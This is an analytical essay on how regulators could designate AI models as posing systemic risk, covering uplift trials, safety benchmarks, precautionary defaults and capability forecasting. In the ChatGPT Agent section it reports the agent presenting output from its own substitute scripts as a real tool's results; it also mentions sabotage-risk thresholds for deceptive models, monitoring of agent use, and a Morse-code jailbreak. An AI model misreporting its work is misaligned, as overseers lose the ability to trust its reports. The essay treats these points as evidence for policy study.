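Gupta and colleagues, most of whom worked at Amazon, tested one unreleased model for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The 527 participants, who had limited training in the relevant science, wrote plans with or without the model, and nobody carried out any part of them. Those without the model had a search engine. Specialists then scored the plans without knowing which ones had been written with the model.

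Gupta and colleagues called the uplift material only if the improvement on some measure was statistically significant and at least 10 per cent of the measure's range, which is one point on a scale from 0 to 10. The improvement also had to appear both when people used the model from the start and when they used it to revise an earlier plan. Separately, the specialists rated whether the model's instructions were as good as an expert's.

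| Domain | Ratings at expert level or above | Material uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 69% | No |
| Biological | 19% | No |
| Radiological | 68% | Yes |
| Nuclear | 26% | No |

The model passed the study's 10 per cent threshold for expert-level instruction in all four domains and did equally well in chemistry and radiological science, but it produced material uplift only in radiological science. An authority that relied on expert ratings alone would therefore have flagged the model in every domain, although in three of them it did not add enough to what people could find for themselves.

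Gupta and colleagues conclude that developers must evaluate each domain separately, because general benchmarks alone cannot predict differences between domains. Results from one model are not enough to establish that benchmarks have this limitation. A moderate level of general ability may suffice for radiological uplift and a higher level for biological uplift, in which case a general index with a different threshold for each domain would work. But finding those thresholds would require direct tests on several models.

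The comparison group matters as much as the domain. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a much smaller trial run by the model's developer. Ten people used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, an existing model, and each had five hours to plan, on paper, how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. The developer acknowledges that the sample was small and the result not statistically significant, but concludes that neither model gives novices material help. The trial had no internet-only group for comparison, so that conclusion has to rest on the quality of the plans.

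A company deciding whether to release a model can sensibly compare it with an existing one, since it wants to know whether the release would increase the risk. But this comparison is a poor basis for designation, because two equally dangerous models would each look harmless compared with the other.

### A second trigger for designation

In *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Vanschoren (2025) proposes a "dual-trigger" framework for classification under the AI Act. The authority would classify models by a combination of general capabilities and results on safety benchmarks. He notes that a highly capable model is not necessarily a high risk, and that a model below the frontier may still be dangerous, for example because it can help with cyberattacks. The benchmarks would cover the main risks in the EU's code of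 practice for general-purpose AI models: cyber offence, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control.

To limit the cost, Vanschoren would test in two tiers. Every general-purpose model would first get a cheap set of capability benchmarks and quick tests for manipulation and loss of control. Models above a minimum level would then get targeted safety tests, as would models intended for sensitive uses such as medical diagnosis or critical infrastructure, even if their general capabilities were weak.

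The tiers fit badly with his second observation. Suppose a company trains a mid-sized model on a lot of chemistry and sells it as an ordinary research assistant. The model scores below the minimum, shows no sign of manipulating anyone and has no designated sensitive use, so it is never given the chemical-weapons test that might have revealed the danger. The authority could lower the minimum, but it would have to run the expensive tests on many more models. Compute thresholds have the same weakness when used as a first filter, although a capability screen can at least identify a model that does well with little compute.

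Vanschoren's wording also leaves it unclear whether a model must meet both triggers or only one. If it must meet both, a weaker but dangerous model would not be classified, and the rule would conflict with Article 51, under which high-impact capabilities are sufficient for classification. If either trigger is enough, the most capable models would be classified even when they pass every safety test. Only the second reading could work without amending the Act. The Commission would then use safety benchmarks as evidence when it considers designating a model by its own decision.

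The benchmarks are not yet good enough to rely on heavily. Vanschoren cites a survey that found 144 sets of safety tests, but many cover very specific problems, and many contain questions written by language models, which can be unreliable. Tests of cyber offence are fairly mature, while those for manipulation and loss of control are at an early stage. He recommends public funding, common testing procedures, review every six months and continuing to use human red-teamers, who can find problems that fixed tests miss.

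### What a model can do and what it tends to do

Some of the safety benchmarks that Vanschoren calls a "propensity filter" measure an ability, such as breaking into a practice network. Others measure a propensity, meaning what a model tends to do. AI Luminate, for instance, measures how well a model resists prompts designed to draw out dangerous answers. A model may resist such a prompt even if it could answer it, or comply but give advice that would never work.

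Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, explain why the two need different mathematics. More ability never makes a model worse at a task, whereas it can have too much or too little of a tendency. They give the example of a choice between $10 for certain, a 50 per cent chance of $30 and a 1 per cent chance of $500. On average these pay $10, $15 and $5. A reckless model takes the last and an excessively cautious one the first, so only a model with moderate caution makes the best choice. If *θ* is the model's caution, and *l* and *u* are the lower and upper limits of the suitable range, the chance of success is roughly proportional to

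1 / (1 + e<sup>−*a*(*θ* − *l*)</sup>) × 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*a*(*u* − *θ*)</sup>).

The first factor is the S-shaped curve that the Epoch index uses for ability, and the second is its mirror image. With limits of −3 and 1 and a slope *a* of 2, their product is 0.96 for a model midway between the limits and 0.02 for a model with a caution of 3. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues then rescale the curve so that it peaks at 1. In their experiments on six families of models, ability and propensity together predicted behaviour better than either alone.

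General ability also seems to reveal little about harmful tendencies. *PropensityBench* (2025), which lets agents choose between safe and harmful tools, found the two largely unrelated across models. In *VirtualCrime* (2026), which simulates criminal tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out each step almost equally well but differed widely in how much unnecessary harm they did. Asking models about their behaviour is also unreliable. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) criticises tests that describe a situation and rate the model's answer, because what a model writes about a scenario may differ from what it does as an agent. Many of the safety benchmarks available to an authority are tests of this kind.

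How much a model's abilities and tendencies each matter for designation depends on the type of harm. Someone who wants a weapon will try to get around a model's refusals, and anyone who can download the parameters can train the refusals away. A tendency to refuse is therefore little protection against deliberate misuse if the model is able to help. Loss of control can happen without a malicious user, so whether a capable model does harm in this way depends largely on what it tends to do.

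Amazon's radiological result shows why the difference matters. The company trained the model further on adversarial examples, updated its content filters and repeated the test, and the uplift no longer exceeded the threshold. That was a good outcome for the product, but the filters did not remove any information from the parameters, and the further training may have taught the model to withhold it. It would be safer for an authority to designate a model by its ability before such measures, and to treat the measures as the way the company fulfils its duties. Otherwise a company could leave the class by adding a filter and would then have no legal duty to keep the filter working.

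### A protein model below the threshold

ESM3 is a model for designing proteins, developed by the company EvolutionaryScale. It learned from billions of natural proteins, much as a language model learns from text. A user supplies part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and the model fills in the rest. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) argues that the AI Act's duties should apply to ESM3, although its training compute was only about 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, a tenth of the EU threshold.

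They divide a biological attack into seven steps, from the first intention to the release, and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier. They think the Commission could designate ESM3, because Annex XIII explicitly mentions biological sequences and the Commission can designate a model below the compute threshold by its own decision.

The first obstacle to this route is that the Commission can designate only general-purpose models. Recital 98 of the Act offers some support for counting ESM3 as one. It says that models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data with self-supervision at scale, should count as having significant generality, and the smallest ESM3 has 1.4 billion. ESM3 also performs several tasks, including predicting a protein's structure and generating new sequences. But it does not meet the language, image or video criterion in the Commission's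 guidelines, which list models of weather or physical systems as examples that are not general-purpose. Qureshi and colleagues conclude that ESM3 does not appear to be meaningfully regulated at present.

The guidelines' position seems stronger. All of ESM3's tasks concern proteins, and if a variety of tasks within one subject were enough, a large chess program that could play, annotate and compose problems would also be general-purpose. Annex XIII does not settle the matter, since a language model that also accepts biological sequences would fit its wording. Qureshi and colleagues would prefer the Commission to designate ESM3 and revise its guidelines, but they also mention two remedies that would not require a broader definition of "general-purpose". Legislators could amend the Act to cover dangerous models that are not general-purpose, or add biological models to the EU's export controls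 on goods with both civilian and military uses.

The compute figure needs correcting as well. Qureshi and colleagues attribute 1.07 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to the smallest version of ESM3, which anyone can download, but EvolutionaryScale gives that figure for the largest version, with 98 billion parameters. Since compute is proportional to parameters, a version one-seventieth the size and trained on the same amount of data would have taken

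1.07 × 10<sup>24</sup> ÷ 70 ≈ 1.5 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP.

That is below even the guidelines' 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP threshold for a general-purpose model. The version that used 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP is available only through the developer's service, with safety filters. So the argument combines the compute of one version with the accessibility of another.

The open version may also be less dangerous than its description suggests. According to its model card, EvolutionaryScale removed data about viruses from the training set, along with some proteins from organisms on an American list of dangerous agents. Qureshi and colleagues based their risk ratings, which they call subjective, on the model's documentation and did not test whether anyone could do more harm with ESM3 than without it. The case appeals to supporters of direct assessment, but it is an extrapolation from the model's general functions.

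ESM3 shows that a compute threshold designed for language models means little for a model trained on other kinds of data. A developer can reach the frontier of protein design with a tenth of the compute at which the EU presumes high-impact capabilities. This isn't evidence that compute ranks language models badly. The Frontier Model Forum proposes keeping a compute screen, with an exception that brings in models trained mainly on biological sequences. That would have caught ESM3 with almost no added burden.

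General-purpose models may also acquire the abilities of specialised ones. *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) describes a test of whether coding agents can recreate biological tools whose developers have published only partial information about them. If agents can do this, restricting access to the original tools offers less protection, and an authority has another dangerous ability to test for in general-purpose models.

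### Cost, access and unforeseen harms

Realistic tests take a lot of time and resources. The Forum calls threat simulations "extremely resource intensive" and doubts that developers could run them for every model. Setting up the laboratory trial took four people more than a year, and METR points out that companies released four new frontier models while the trial was running. A company typically has a few days to a few weeks between the end of training and the planned release.

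METR says a shortage of people who can organise such studies is a bigger obstacle than money. The trial cost $1.9 million, while METR estimates that two leading biology question sets cost $0.4 million and $2.9 million to create. Anthropic spent about five thousand times the trial's cost on compute and infrastructure in a single quarter of 2026. Most of the trial's costs were fixed, so including another model would have added little. METR suggests running perhaps two thorough trials a year and using the results to check the cheap tests that companies run on every model in between.

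That is a reasonable plan, but it relies on extrapolation for most models. They would never take part in a trial, and the authority would judge them by question sets whose relation to real uplift it had measured on earlier models. METR also limits the proposal to releases that a company can partly reverse by tightening its safeguards. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once others have downloaded its parameters, so the thorough test would have to happen before release.

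Direct assessment also depends on the developer's cooperation. An outsider can estimate training compute from the chips a company rents, but only the company can provide an unreleased model or a version without safety restrictions. The American scheme is voluntary, and the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* quotes a clause saying the order must not be read as authorising mandatory licensing. The order also leaves companies uncertain. WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's publication, notes that it does not define "advanced cyber capabilities" and that agencies will share results with developers only "as appropriate". Secrecy makes it harder to train a model for the test, but a company that cannot see the standard or its own result would struggle to contest a designation.

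Legislators can solve part of this problem by requiring developers to give evaluators access, and evaluators need no permission to test open-weight models. Good elicitation is harder to compel, because the developer's own engineers know best how to bring out the model's full ability, and they have no reason to try hard if a high score brings extra duties. The strength of a negative result as evidence then depends on how much effort the evaluators themselves could put into elicitation.

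The objection about unforeseen harms is harder to answer, because evaluators can test only for dangers that somebody has thought of. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that people often discover unexpected abilities and tendencies after release, and gives the example of a system that would explain how to build bombs if someone asked in Morse code. Pachocki's warning about abilities that nobody can yet name is a more general form of the same worry.

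The gap is smaller in law than it looks, because Article 3(65) of the Act defines systemic risk in terms of actual or "reasonably foreseeable" harm, and a designation based on a danger that nobody had foreseen would be hard to justify. But that wording only protects the authority from criticism, not the people whom such a danger might injure. Red-teamers can search for unforeseen dangers without a fixed list, and the Forum advises developers to consult experts whenever a model gains a new kind of ability, such as operating a computer, even if its benchmark scores are unremarkable.

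OpenAI's EUREKA-Bench takes another approach, measuring whether a model can invent new methods in computational biology. Turner quotes the company as reasoning that scientific creativity could lead to dangerous research that is hard to anticipate. The test may well give a useful warning, but it measures a broad ability and leaves the evaluator to infer dangers that nobody has tested for, which direct assessment was supposed to avoid.

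## The case for treating a model as capable until shown otherwise

An authority can use all these methods and still not know whether a model has a dangerous ability. The model's compute and benchmark scores may place it near the level of concern, the quick tests may give mixed results, and a realistic trial may be months away. The authority has to decide anyway, because waiting leaves the model out of the class. In this situation, some developers by default treat the model as capable until they can show that it is not.

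### How much doubt is enough

The argument for such a default starts from the unequal costs of the two errors. Let *p* be the probability that the model has the ability, given all the evidence so far, *F* the cost of a false alarm and *M* the cost of a missed model. Designating the model has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *F*, because designation is a mistake only if the model lacks the ability. Leaving it out has an expected cost of *p* × *M*. Designation is therefore the cheaper choice whenever

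*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

If missing a high-capability model does twenty times as much harm as a false alarm, the threshold for designating a model is a 1/21, or about 5 per cent, probability that it is high-capability. If the two errors are equally harmful, the threshold is 50 per cent. An authority that waits until it is 95 per cent sure is acting as if a false alarm were nineteen times as harmful as a missed model, which would be hard to justify when the risk involves biological weapons.

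*M* is the hardest term to estimate. It is the loss that designation would have prevented, which is far less than the full cost of a catastrophe because most capable models will never contribute to one and safeguards sometimes fail. Suppose, with invented figures, that a pandemic would cost $1 trillion, leaving a capable model undesignated adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing one, and the extra duties cost $5 million. *M* is then $100 million, twenty times *F*. If the added chance were one in a million, *M* would be only $1 million, and the authority should designate the model only if *p* exceeded 83 per cent. Nobody can estimate such chances to within a factor of 100, so two people who agree on *p* may still disagree about whether to designate the model.

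The threshold also depends on what the duties cost. If they cost $50 million instead of $5 million, it rises from 5 per cent to 33 per cent. Treating a model as capable by default may therefore be unreasonable when the precautions are expensive, even if it makes sense when they are cheap.

### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic has used a default of this kind since October 2024. According to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, the company then stopped relying on tests specified in advance and began to require an affirmative case that each model was far enough below the policy's capability thresholds. When Anthropic first applied the rule, it explained that a model had to get the stricter safeguards if the company could not yet make that case.

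That was in May 2025, with the release of Claude Opus 4. The threshold in question was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The safeguards were those of AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. Anthropic published many of the biological test results in the system card for Claude Opus 4 and its weaker sibling, Claude Sonnet 4:

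| Test | Lines set by Anthropic | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial: score relative to people with only the internet | Up to 2.8 times is acceptable; 5 times or more is a significant added risk | 2.53 times | 1.70 times |
| First long virology task | Below 50% rules the ability out; above 80% rules it in | 83% | 55% |
| Second long virology task | The same | 72% | 63.5% |
| Weapons questions answered better than experts, out of 33 | 27 | 17 | 17 |

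Opus 4 scored below the risk threshold in the planning trial and well below it on the questions. On one virology task it scored above the level that counts as having the ability, and on the other it scored between that level and the safe one. The other evidence was just as mixed. Specialists from the consulting firm Deloitte found substantially more risk in parts of the process of acquiring a weapon, but they also found that the model made errors that would have stopped many attackers. Even Anthropic's previous model had beaten the experts on a set of virology questions with images, so that test could no longer separate dangerous models from harmless ones.

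The planning trial was also small. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan. Deloitte's graders gave the internet-only group an average of 25 per cent (±13 points) and the Opus 4 group 63 per cent (±13 points). At the extremes of those ranges, the model could have multiplied scores by anything from 1.3 to 6.3, so a result of 2.53 is weak evidence that the true figure is below 2.8. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, also noticed that five times the internet-only score would be 125 per cent, which nobody could reach if the maximum was 100, and Anthropic did not publish the range of possible scores.

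Anthropic was also unsure how much practical laboratory skill matters compared with knowledge, and how reliably better plans on paper would lead to success in reality. It concluded that it could not rule out the need for ASL-3 and provisionally applied the safeguards. It released Sonnet 4 under the older, lighter standard, even though both its virology scores were above the level that would have ruled the ability out. Anthropic weighed the results together rather than letting any single doubtful one decide the matter. Sonnet 4 was further from the threshold on most of the tests, though the two models tied on the weapons questions.

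Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes what this involved. Safety classifiers monitor users' questions and Claude's answers, and block a narrow range of material about biological weapons. The company also tightened its protection against theft of the model's parameters and paid outsiders to look for ways around the classifiers. The safeguards required moderately more computation and blocked some legitimate questions by mistake. Anthropic had decided before the tests to give its next top model these protections, partly so that it could practise before they became necessary. The formula leaves out this benefit of false alarms, which is that practice on a harmless model makes the safeguards less burdensome and more effective for a dangerous one.

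Ho and Berg, writing for Epoch AI, compared eight companies' biological evaluations. They found no strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons, but they considered Anthropic's decision largely justified because the tests showed that the danger was plausible and could not rule it out. These conclusions are compatible if a model should be treated as capable once the probability that it is capable reaches about 5 per cent.

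### ChatGPT Agent

In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, which could browse the web, run code and carry out tasks over many steps. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the counterpart of Anthropic's policy, a model has "High" biological capability if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) says that OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could do this, but chose to treat it as High as a precaution.

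The agent did slightly better than OpenAI's o3 on some tests and no better on others. On open-ended questions about faulty laboratory protocols, it scored higher than any earlier OpenAI model tested but lower than the median expert, who got 42 per cent. On virology troubleshooting it did no better than its predecessors, though all of them beat the average human score. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, gave the agent ten very hard questions that required a thorough search of the literature. The agent answered four, while o3 averaged 1.5. It also designed DNA fragments for a common laboratory technique almost perfectly. But when it could not install a piece of biological design software, it wrote substitute scripts and presented their output as the real tool's results.

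Seven outside experts then spent three to five hours each with a version that did not refuse requests. They rated its success at about 7.7 out of 10 and thought it could help graduate students a great deal. They were more doubtful that it would help people with less experience, because some of its mistakes could set even a semi-experienced person back by months. Some tests also went wrong. While SecureBio was running two of its question sets, the product began to answer after about 15 seconds of reasoning instead of a long search, and its scores fell below o3's. OpenAI regards all these results as a lower bound on the model's abilities.

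OpenAI gave a reason for caution that Anthropic had not stressed. Its previous models were already on the verge of the High threshold, and several recent improvements that each looked minor could together push a model over it. This is a good argument against comparing each model only with the last one, since a developer who did that might never find a step large enough to count. But it doesn't establish that the threshold lies between o3 and ChatGPT Agent, and a developer could have made the same argument one model earlier.

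*Risky Business*, an analysis from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, lists the decision among the practices that other developers could copy. OpenAI soon repeated it in the system card for GPT-5, where it treated the model's reasoning version as High in almost the same words. It later treated GPT-5.5 Instant as High for both biology and cybersecurity, the first of its Instant models to get this treatment.

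In August 2026 OpenAI applied the default one level higher, to "Critical" cyber capability. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that, after a few days of tests on an upcoming model called Astra, the company could not rule out that level. A model is Critical if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and write working attacks on them without human help. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including in training. If OpenAI had waited for proof, that work would have continued under the old controls while the model, though not yet on sale, could already do damage from inside the company.

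### Anthropic's change of course

By early 2026, Anthropic was finding its own thresholds hard to apply. One covered models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but admitted that ruling this out was getting harder and relied on more subjective judgment than it would like. It had therefore promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not it crossed the threshold.

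Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the whole policy. Version 3.0 keeps the ASL-3 protections for models that might help make known chemical or biological weapons, but Anthropic no longer implies that it will stop developing or releasing models if it cannot keep the risk acceptable. The strictest safeguards for future models became recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic will promote but does not promise to follow alone. The policy now also requires the company to publish goals for its safety work and, every three to six months, a report on the risks of its models.

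Anthropic (2026) explained why it adopted this default and acknowledged the default's weaknesses. Its models now pass most of the biological tests that it can run quickly, so it can't argue convincingly that the risk is low, but passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high either. The company supported a large laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that stronger models are available before they finish. Anthropic calls this a "zone of ambiguity". It had hoped that crossing a threshold would give it evidence to persuade governments and other companies to act. Instead it applied safeguards because it was unsure, and its uncertainty was a weak argument for others to do the same.

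The other reasons concern cost and competition. The ASL-3 safeguards had been affordable, but some of those planned for higher levels might be impossible for one company to implement alone. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which considers security against the most capable states "currently not possible". Anthropic also argues that if it stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

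Both points affect the decision rule. Stopping development makes *F* enormous. If rivals are about to release equally capable models, stopping also prevents less harm, which makes *M* smaller. The probability needed to justify acting on doubt then rises steeply, perhaps beyond what any available test could establish. An authority that binds every company would stop the rivals too, so Anthropic's reasoning is a stronger argument against a unilateral promise than against a legal rule.

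Incentives were also a problem. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, report the company's view that the old policy discouraged it from declaring that a model had crossed a threshold, because the declaration would trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause. This could have given outsiders a misleading picture of the risk. Such reluctance is to be expected when the company that makes the decision bears all the loss from a false alarm (*F*) but only part of the loss from a missed model (*M*). If a missed model harms society twenty times as much as a false alarm but the company would bear only a tenth of that loss, the company's interests favour designation only above a 33 per cent probability that the model has crossed the threshold, while society's favour it above 5 per cent. A default in favour of designation narrows this gap only if someone other than the company judges whether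 doubt remains.

Williams and Freund, who write for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) but give their own views, disliked Anthropic's new policy at first but became more positive as they studied it. They worry most that dropping the promise to pause makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. However, they had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and the old policy let the company lower its safeguards if competitors had weaker ones. On balance, they prefer an honest statement of limits to a promise that the company would not keep. They value the risk reports but object that Anthropic still largely evaluates its own work.

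### What the policies do with doubt now

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July 2026, handles doubt differently for different dangers. For known chemical and biological weapons, the company keeps its ASL-3 protections or better ones, so a doubtful test result changes little. For models that might sabotage the company's own work, the threshold applies once it is "plausible" that a model with wide access and some capacity for deception could do serious harm. A fairly simple safety argument may be enough while the risk is merely plausible, but the company needs a stronger one as the risk becomes harder to exclude.

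One way to reach the threshold for automating AI research is for the rate of AI progress to double. Anthropic must have observed or come to expect the doubling, but it only has to be plausible that automation is a substantial cause. Once a model passes any of these thresholds, the policy recommends that the developer make a "strong argument" that catastrophe will not become significantly more likely, so the burden of proof is still on the developer. Anthropic admits that people may disagree about what makes an argument strong. After reviewing one of Anthropic's risk reports, METR did not consider the evidence strong enough to confidently rule out misalignment.

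OpenAI has fixed capability levels and decides case by case which one to apply. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks a few areas of dangerous capability and requires safeguards once a model reaches High in one of them. An internal safety advisory group recommended treating ChatGPT Agent as High, and the company agreed. When in doubt, OpenAI has chosen the higher level in biology and, with Astra, in cybersecurity. But another company, or a court, could not work out from its decisions about ChatGPT Agent, GPT-5 and Astra how much doubt justifies the higher level.

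Google DeepMind builds a margin into its tests by setting alert thresholds, which are meant to warn that a model may reach a critical capability level before the next round of testing. Under the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, when a model sets off an alert, the company assesses how close it is to the critical level and draws up a response. The alert alone does not settle how the company will treat the model. This approach depends heavily on the quality of the tests. Ho and Berg found in 2025 that about 80 per cent of Google DeepMind's biological evaluations were automatically graded question sets, on which a low score is reassuring but a high one is hard to interpret.

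### Getting out of the class

The most practical objection to the default is that a model may never leave the class. Nobody can prove that a model lacks an ability under every possible prompt, so "cannot rule out", read literally, covers every model. Anthropic attached no probability to the phrase in its announcement. The company said it might remove the ASL-3 protections from Opus 4 if further tests were reassuring, but such evidence is slow to gather, as the laboratory trial showed.

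A stated probability gives a model a way out. Suppose an authority starts with a 30 per cent chance that a model has the ability, and a good test would detect the ability in 80 per cent of the models that have it, with no false positives. If the test finds nothing, the probability falls to

(0.3 × 0.2) / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7) ≈ 8 per cent,

which is still above a 5 per cent line. A second such test with the same result would bring it down to about 2 per cent, and the model could leave. This assumes that the second test does not repeat the mistakes of the first, which is optimistic if the same people choose the prompts. But the treatment of Sonnet 4 shows that developers can exclude a model even when some of its results are doubtful. The default also has to apply to a named ability. An authority that tried to apply it to dangers nobody has yet imagined would have no test that could ever lower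 the probability.

Critics can also object that the default blurs the difference between a model known to be dangerous and one that might be. This happened almost immediately with ChatGPT Agent. Fortune (2025) explained the High classification as meaning that the model "can provide meaningful assistance" to novices, although OpenAI had no definitive evidence that it could. After several such decisions, outsiders cannot tell how many of the models labelled High have the ability. An authority could fix this fairly easily by giving provisional designations a separate label and publishing the evidence for each. It could also set a date for reviewing them, because a company that has already paid for the safeguards has less reason to pay for a trial that would settle the question.

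The failure to persuade governments is harder to answer, since it comes from Anthropic's own experience. A company that says "we are not sure, so we took precautions" gives a sceptical legislator little reason to require the same precautions of everyone. But a legislator can pass a rule about doubtful models without knowing that a particular one is dangerous, just as building codes require fire exits in buildings that will probably never burn. A developer in Anthropic's position would have to show that the chance of a model being dangerous is above a few per cent, that the harm would be very large and that the precautions are affordable. It could make a reasonable case on all three points for ASL-3, but it could not show that safeguards are affordable when no company yet knows how to build them.

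## Do the abilities a model has shown predict the ones it has not?

Every form of extrapolation assumes that what people know about a model is a guide to what they do not know. How safe this assumption is depends on what the authority wants to predict. Researchers have fairly good evidence about predicting a model's average performance across many tasks, which may be all the authority needs to decide whether the model ranks with the best. They have mixed evidence about predicting performance on one named task, such as breaking into a company's network, and hardly any about predicting whether a model has an important ability that nobody has thought to list.

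### Averages over many tasks

An average is easier to predict than the scores that make it up, because some of the errors cancel. Suppose a forecaster is typically wrong by 15 points on a single task, sometimes too high and sometimes too low. If the errors on 36 tasks are independent, the forecast of their average will typically be wrong by 15 ÷ √36 = 2.5 points. David Owen found a similar pattern in 2024 when he related models' BIG-bench results to their training compute. He could predict the overall score but not individual task scores, according to *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025).

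Errors that affect every task at once do not cancel out. Epoch AI fitted two connected straight lines to the record scores on its capability index from December 2021 to December 2025. The record rose by about 8.3 points a year until April 2024 and by about 15.5 points a year after that, when developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. Extending the earlier line from GPT-4 Turbo's score of about 127 that April would have given a forecast of about 141 for November 2025, but Gemini 3 Pro scored 154. The forecast would have been about 13 points too low, which is roughly the difference between GPT-4o and o1.

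The steeper line has been more accurate. Extended from Gemini 3 Pro, it gives about 169 for November 2026, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 that month. Epoch AI also notes that Fable 5.2 scored above the trend. Changes in the scale could explain some of the gap, since Epoch AI's score for GPT-6 Astra moved from 166 to 169 during the autumn. The five-point gap equals about four months of progress at the recent rate. An authority that only wants to know which models are near the frontier can allow for an error of that size, and the EU's standard of matching "the most advanced" models requires roughly that judgment.

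A general score also helps predict a model's result on a test that was left out of that score. Pimpale and colleagues put 38 models in order of release and repeatedly used the older ones to predict the newer ones' scores on six benchmarks of written questions and instructions. The typical error was 6.8 percentage points when they predicted each benchmark from the main component of the other five, 10.2 points when they used pretraining compute, and 14.6 points when they used only the release date. Abilities that a model has shown are therefore a better guide than the inputs to its training, at least among tests that resemble one another.

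### A single named task

Performance on individual tasks is much less regular. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that on 18 of them, or 39 per cent, performance followed a simple curve as pretraining loss fell. On the rest, scores rose and then dropped, jumped suddenly, scattered widely, had no visible trend or fell as the models got better.

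The 39 per cent figure excludes steep S-shaped rises, which are hard to extrapolate. It also depends on details of the experiments, so it is not the share of all abilities that anyone could ever predict. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that two research groups had used and found different trends on three of them. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, one group's scores went up and down while the other's followed a clean curve. The groups had given the models different numbers of answer choices. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one group saw no trend because its models were too similar in loss.

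Better experiments remove some of the disorder. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, studied how pretraining loss scales in very small models, where other researchers had found scaling laws unreliable. They found an accurate law when they tried 256 training settings at each size, but could see none when they tried only four. They still warn that small errors compound in extrapolations to larger models. A developer can run a search over that many settings, but an authority that collects published results is limited to the settings developers happened to use.

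The more successful forecasts extend only a little beyond the models they are fitted to. Krajewski and colleagues found that a curve fitted to smaller training runs could predict the accuracy of runs up to 6.7 times larger to within 3 percentage points on average. The largest runs they predicted used about 4 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, roughly 1/250 of the EU threshold. They also left out of the fit any run that scored less than 5 points above random guessing, because such results are noisy. Excluding them is statistically sensible, but an authority worried about an ability that has not appeared yet would have only such results. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) reports that, on the benchmark it studied, forecasts were useful only if the largest model in the fit had at least about a hundredth of the compute of the model being predicted.

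A curve that fits past results well may still extrapolate badly. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) fitted curves to the first 80,000 steps of a training run and used them to predict accuracy at 1.4 million steps. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages, every curve fitted the early data closely, but the prediction from loss was wrong by 9.4 percentage points and the one from compute by 10.5. The prediction from a measure built for the task, using examples of expert performance on it, was wrong by 0.3 points.

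That result is impressive, but it depends on first choosing the task and collecting examples of how to do it well. For a dangerous task, those two steps are already much of the work of building a direct test.

### Sudden gains and how people score them

Part of the dispute about named tasks concerns abilities that seem to appear suddenly. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described abilities that were absent in smaller models and appeared abruptly in larger ones. In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued that many of these jumps came from how researchers had scored the tests. Pimpale and colleagues summarise Schaeffer's finding as showing that the same improvement can look like a jump on one measure and a smooth rise on another.

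All-or-nothing scoring has this effect when a task has many steps. Suppose a task has ten steps, all of which must be right, and the model gets each one right with probability *p*, independently of the others. The model then completes the task with probability *p*<sup>10</sup>.

| Success at each step | Success at the whole task |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 60% |
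| 0.99 | 90% |

While a model's success rate on each step rises from 0.50 to 0.80, a researcher who records only completed tasks sees few completions. When the rate then rises from 0.80 to 0.95, the share of tasks completed jumps from 11 to 60 per cent. Had the researcher recorded the steps, they would have seen steady progress throughout and could have warned of the jump.

This helps explain sudden gains, but they can still be dangerous. Someone who wants to break into a network gains little from a model that completes only nine of the ten steps, so the danger arrives late and quickly. Forecasts based on step results are also sensitive to small errors. If an evaluator estimates the success rate per step at 0.90 and the true rate is between 0.87 and 0.93, the chance of completing all ten steps is between 25 and 48 per cent. An average over the steps can mislead even more, because a model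 that always succeeds at nine steps and always fails at the tenth averages 0.90 but never completes the task.

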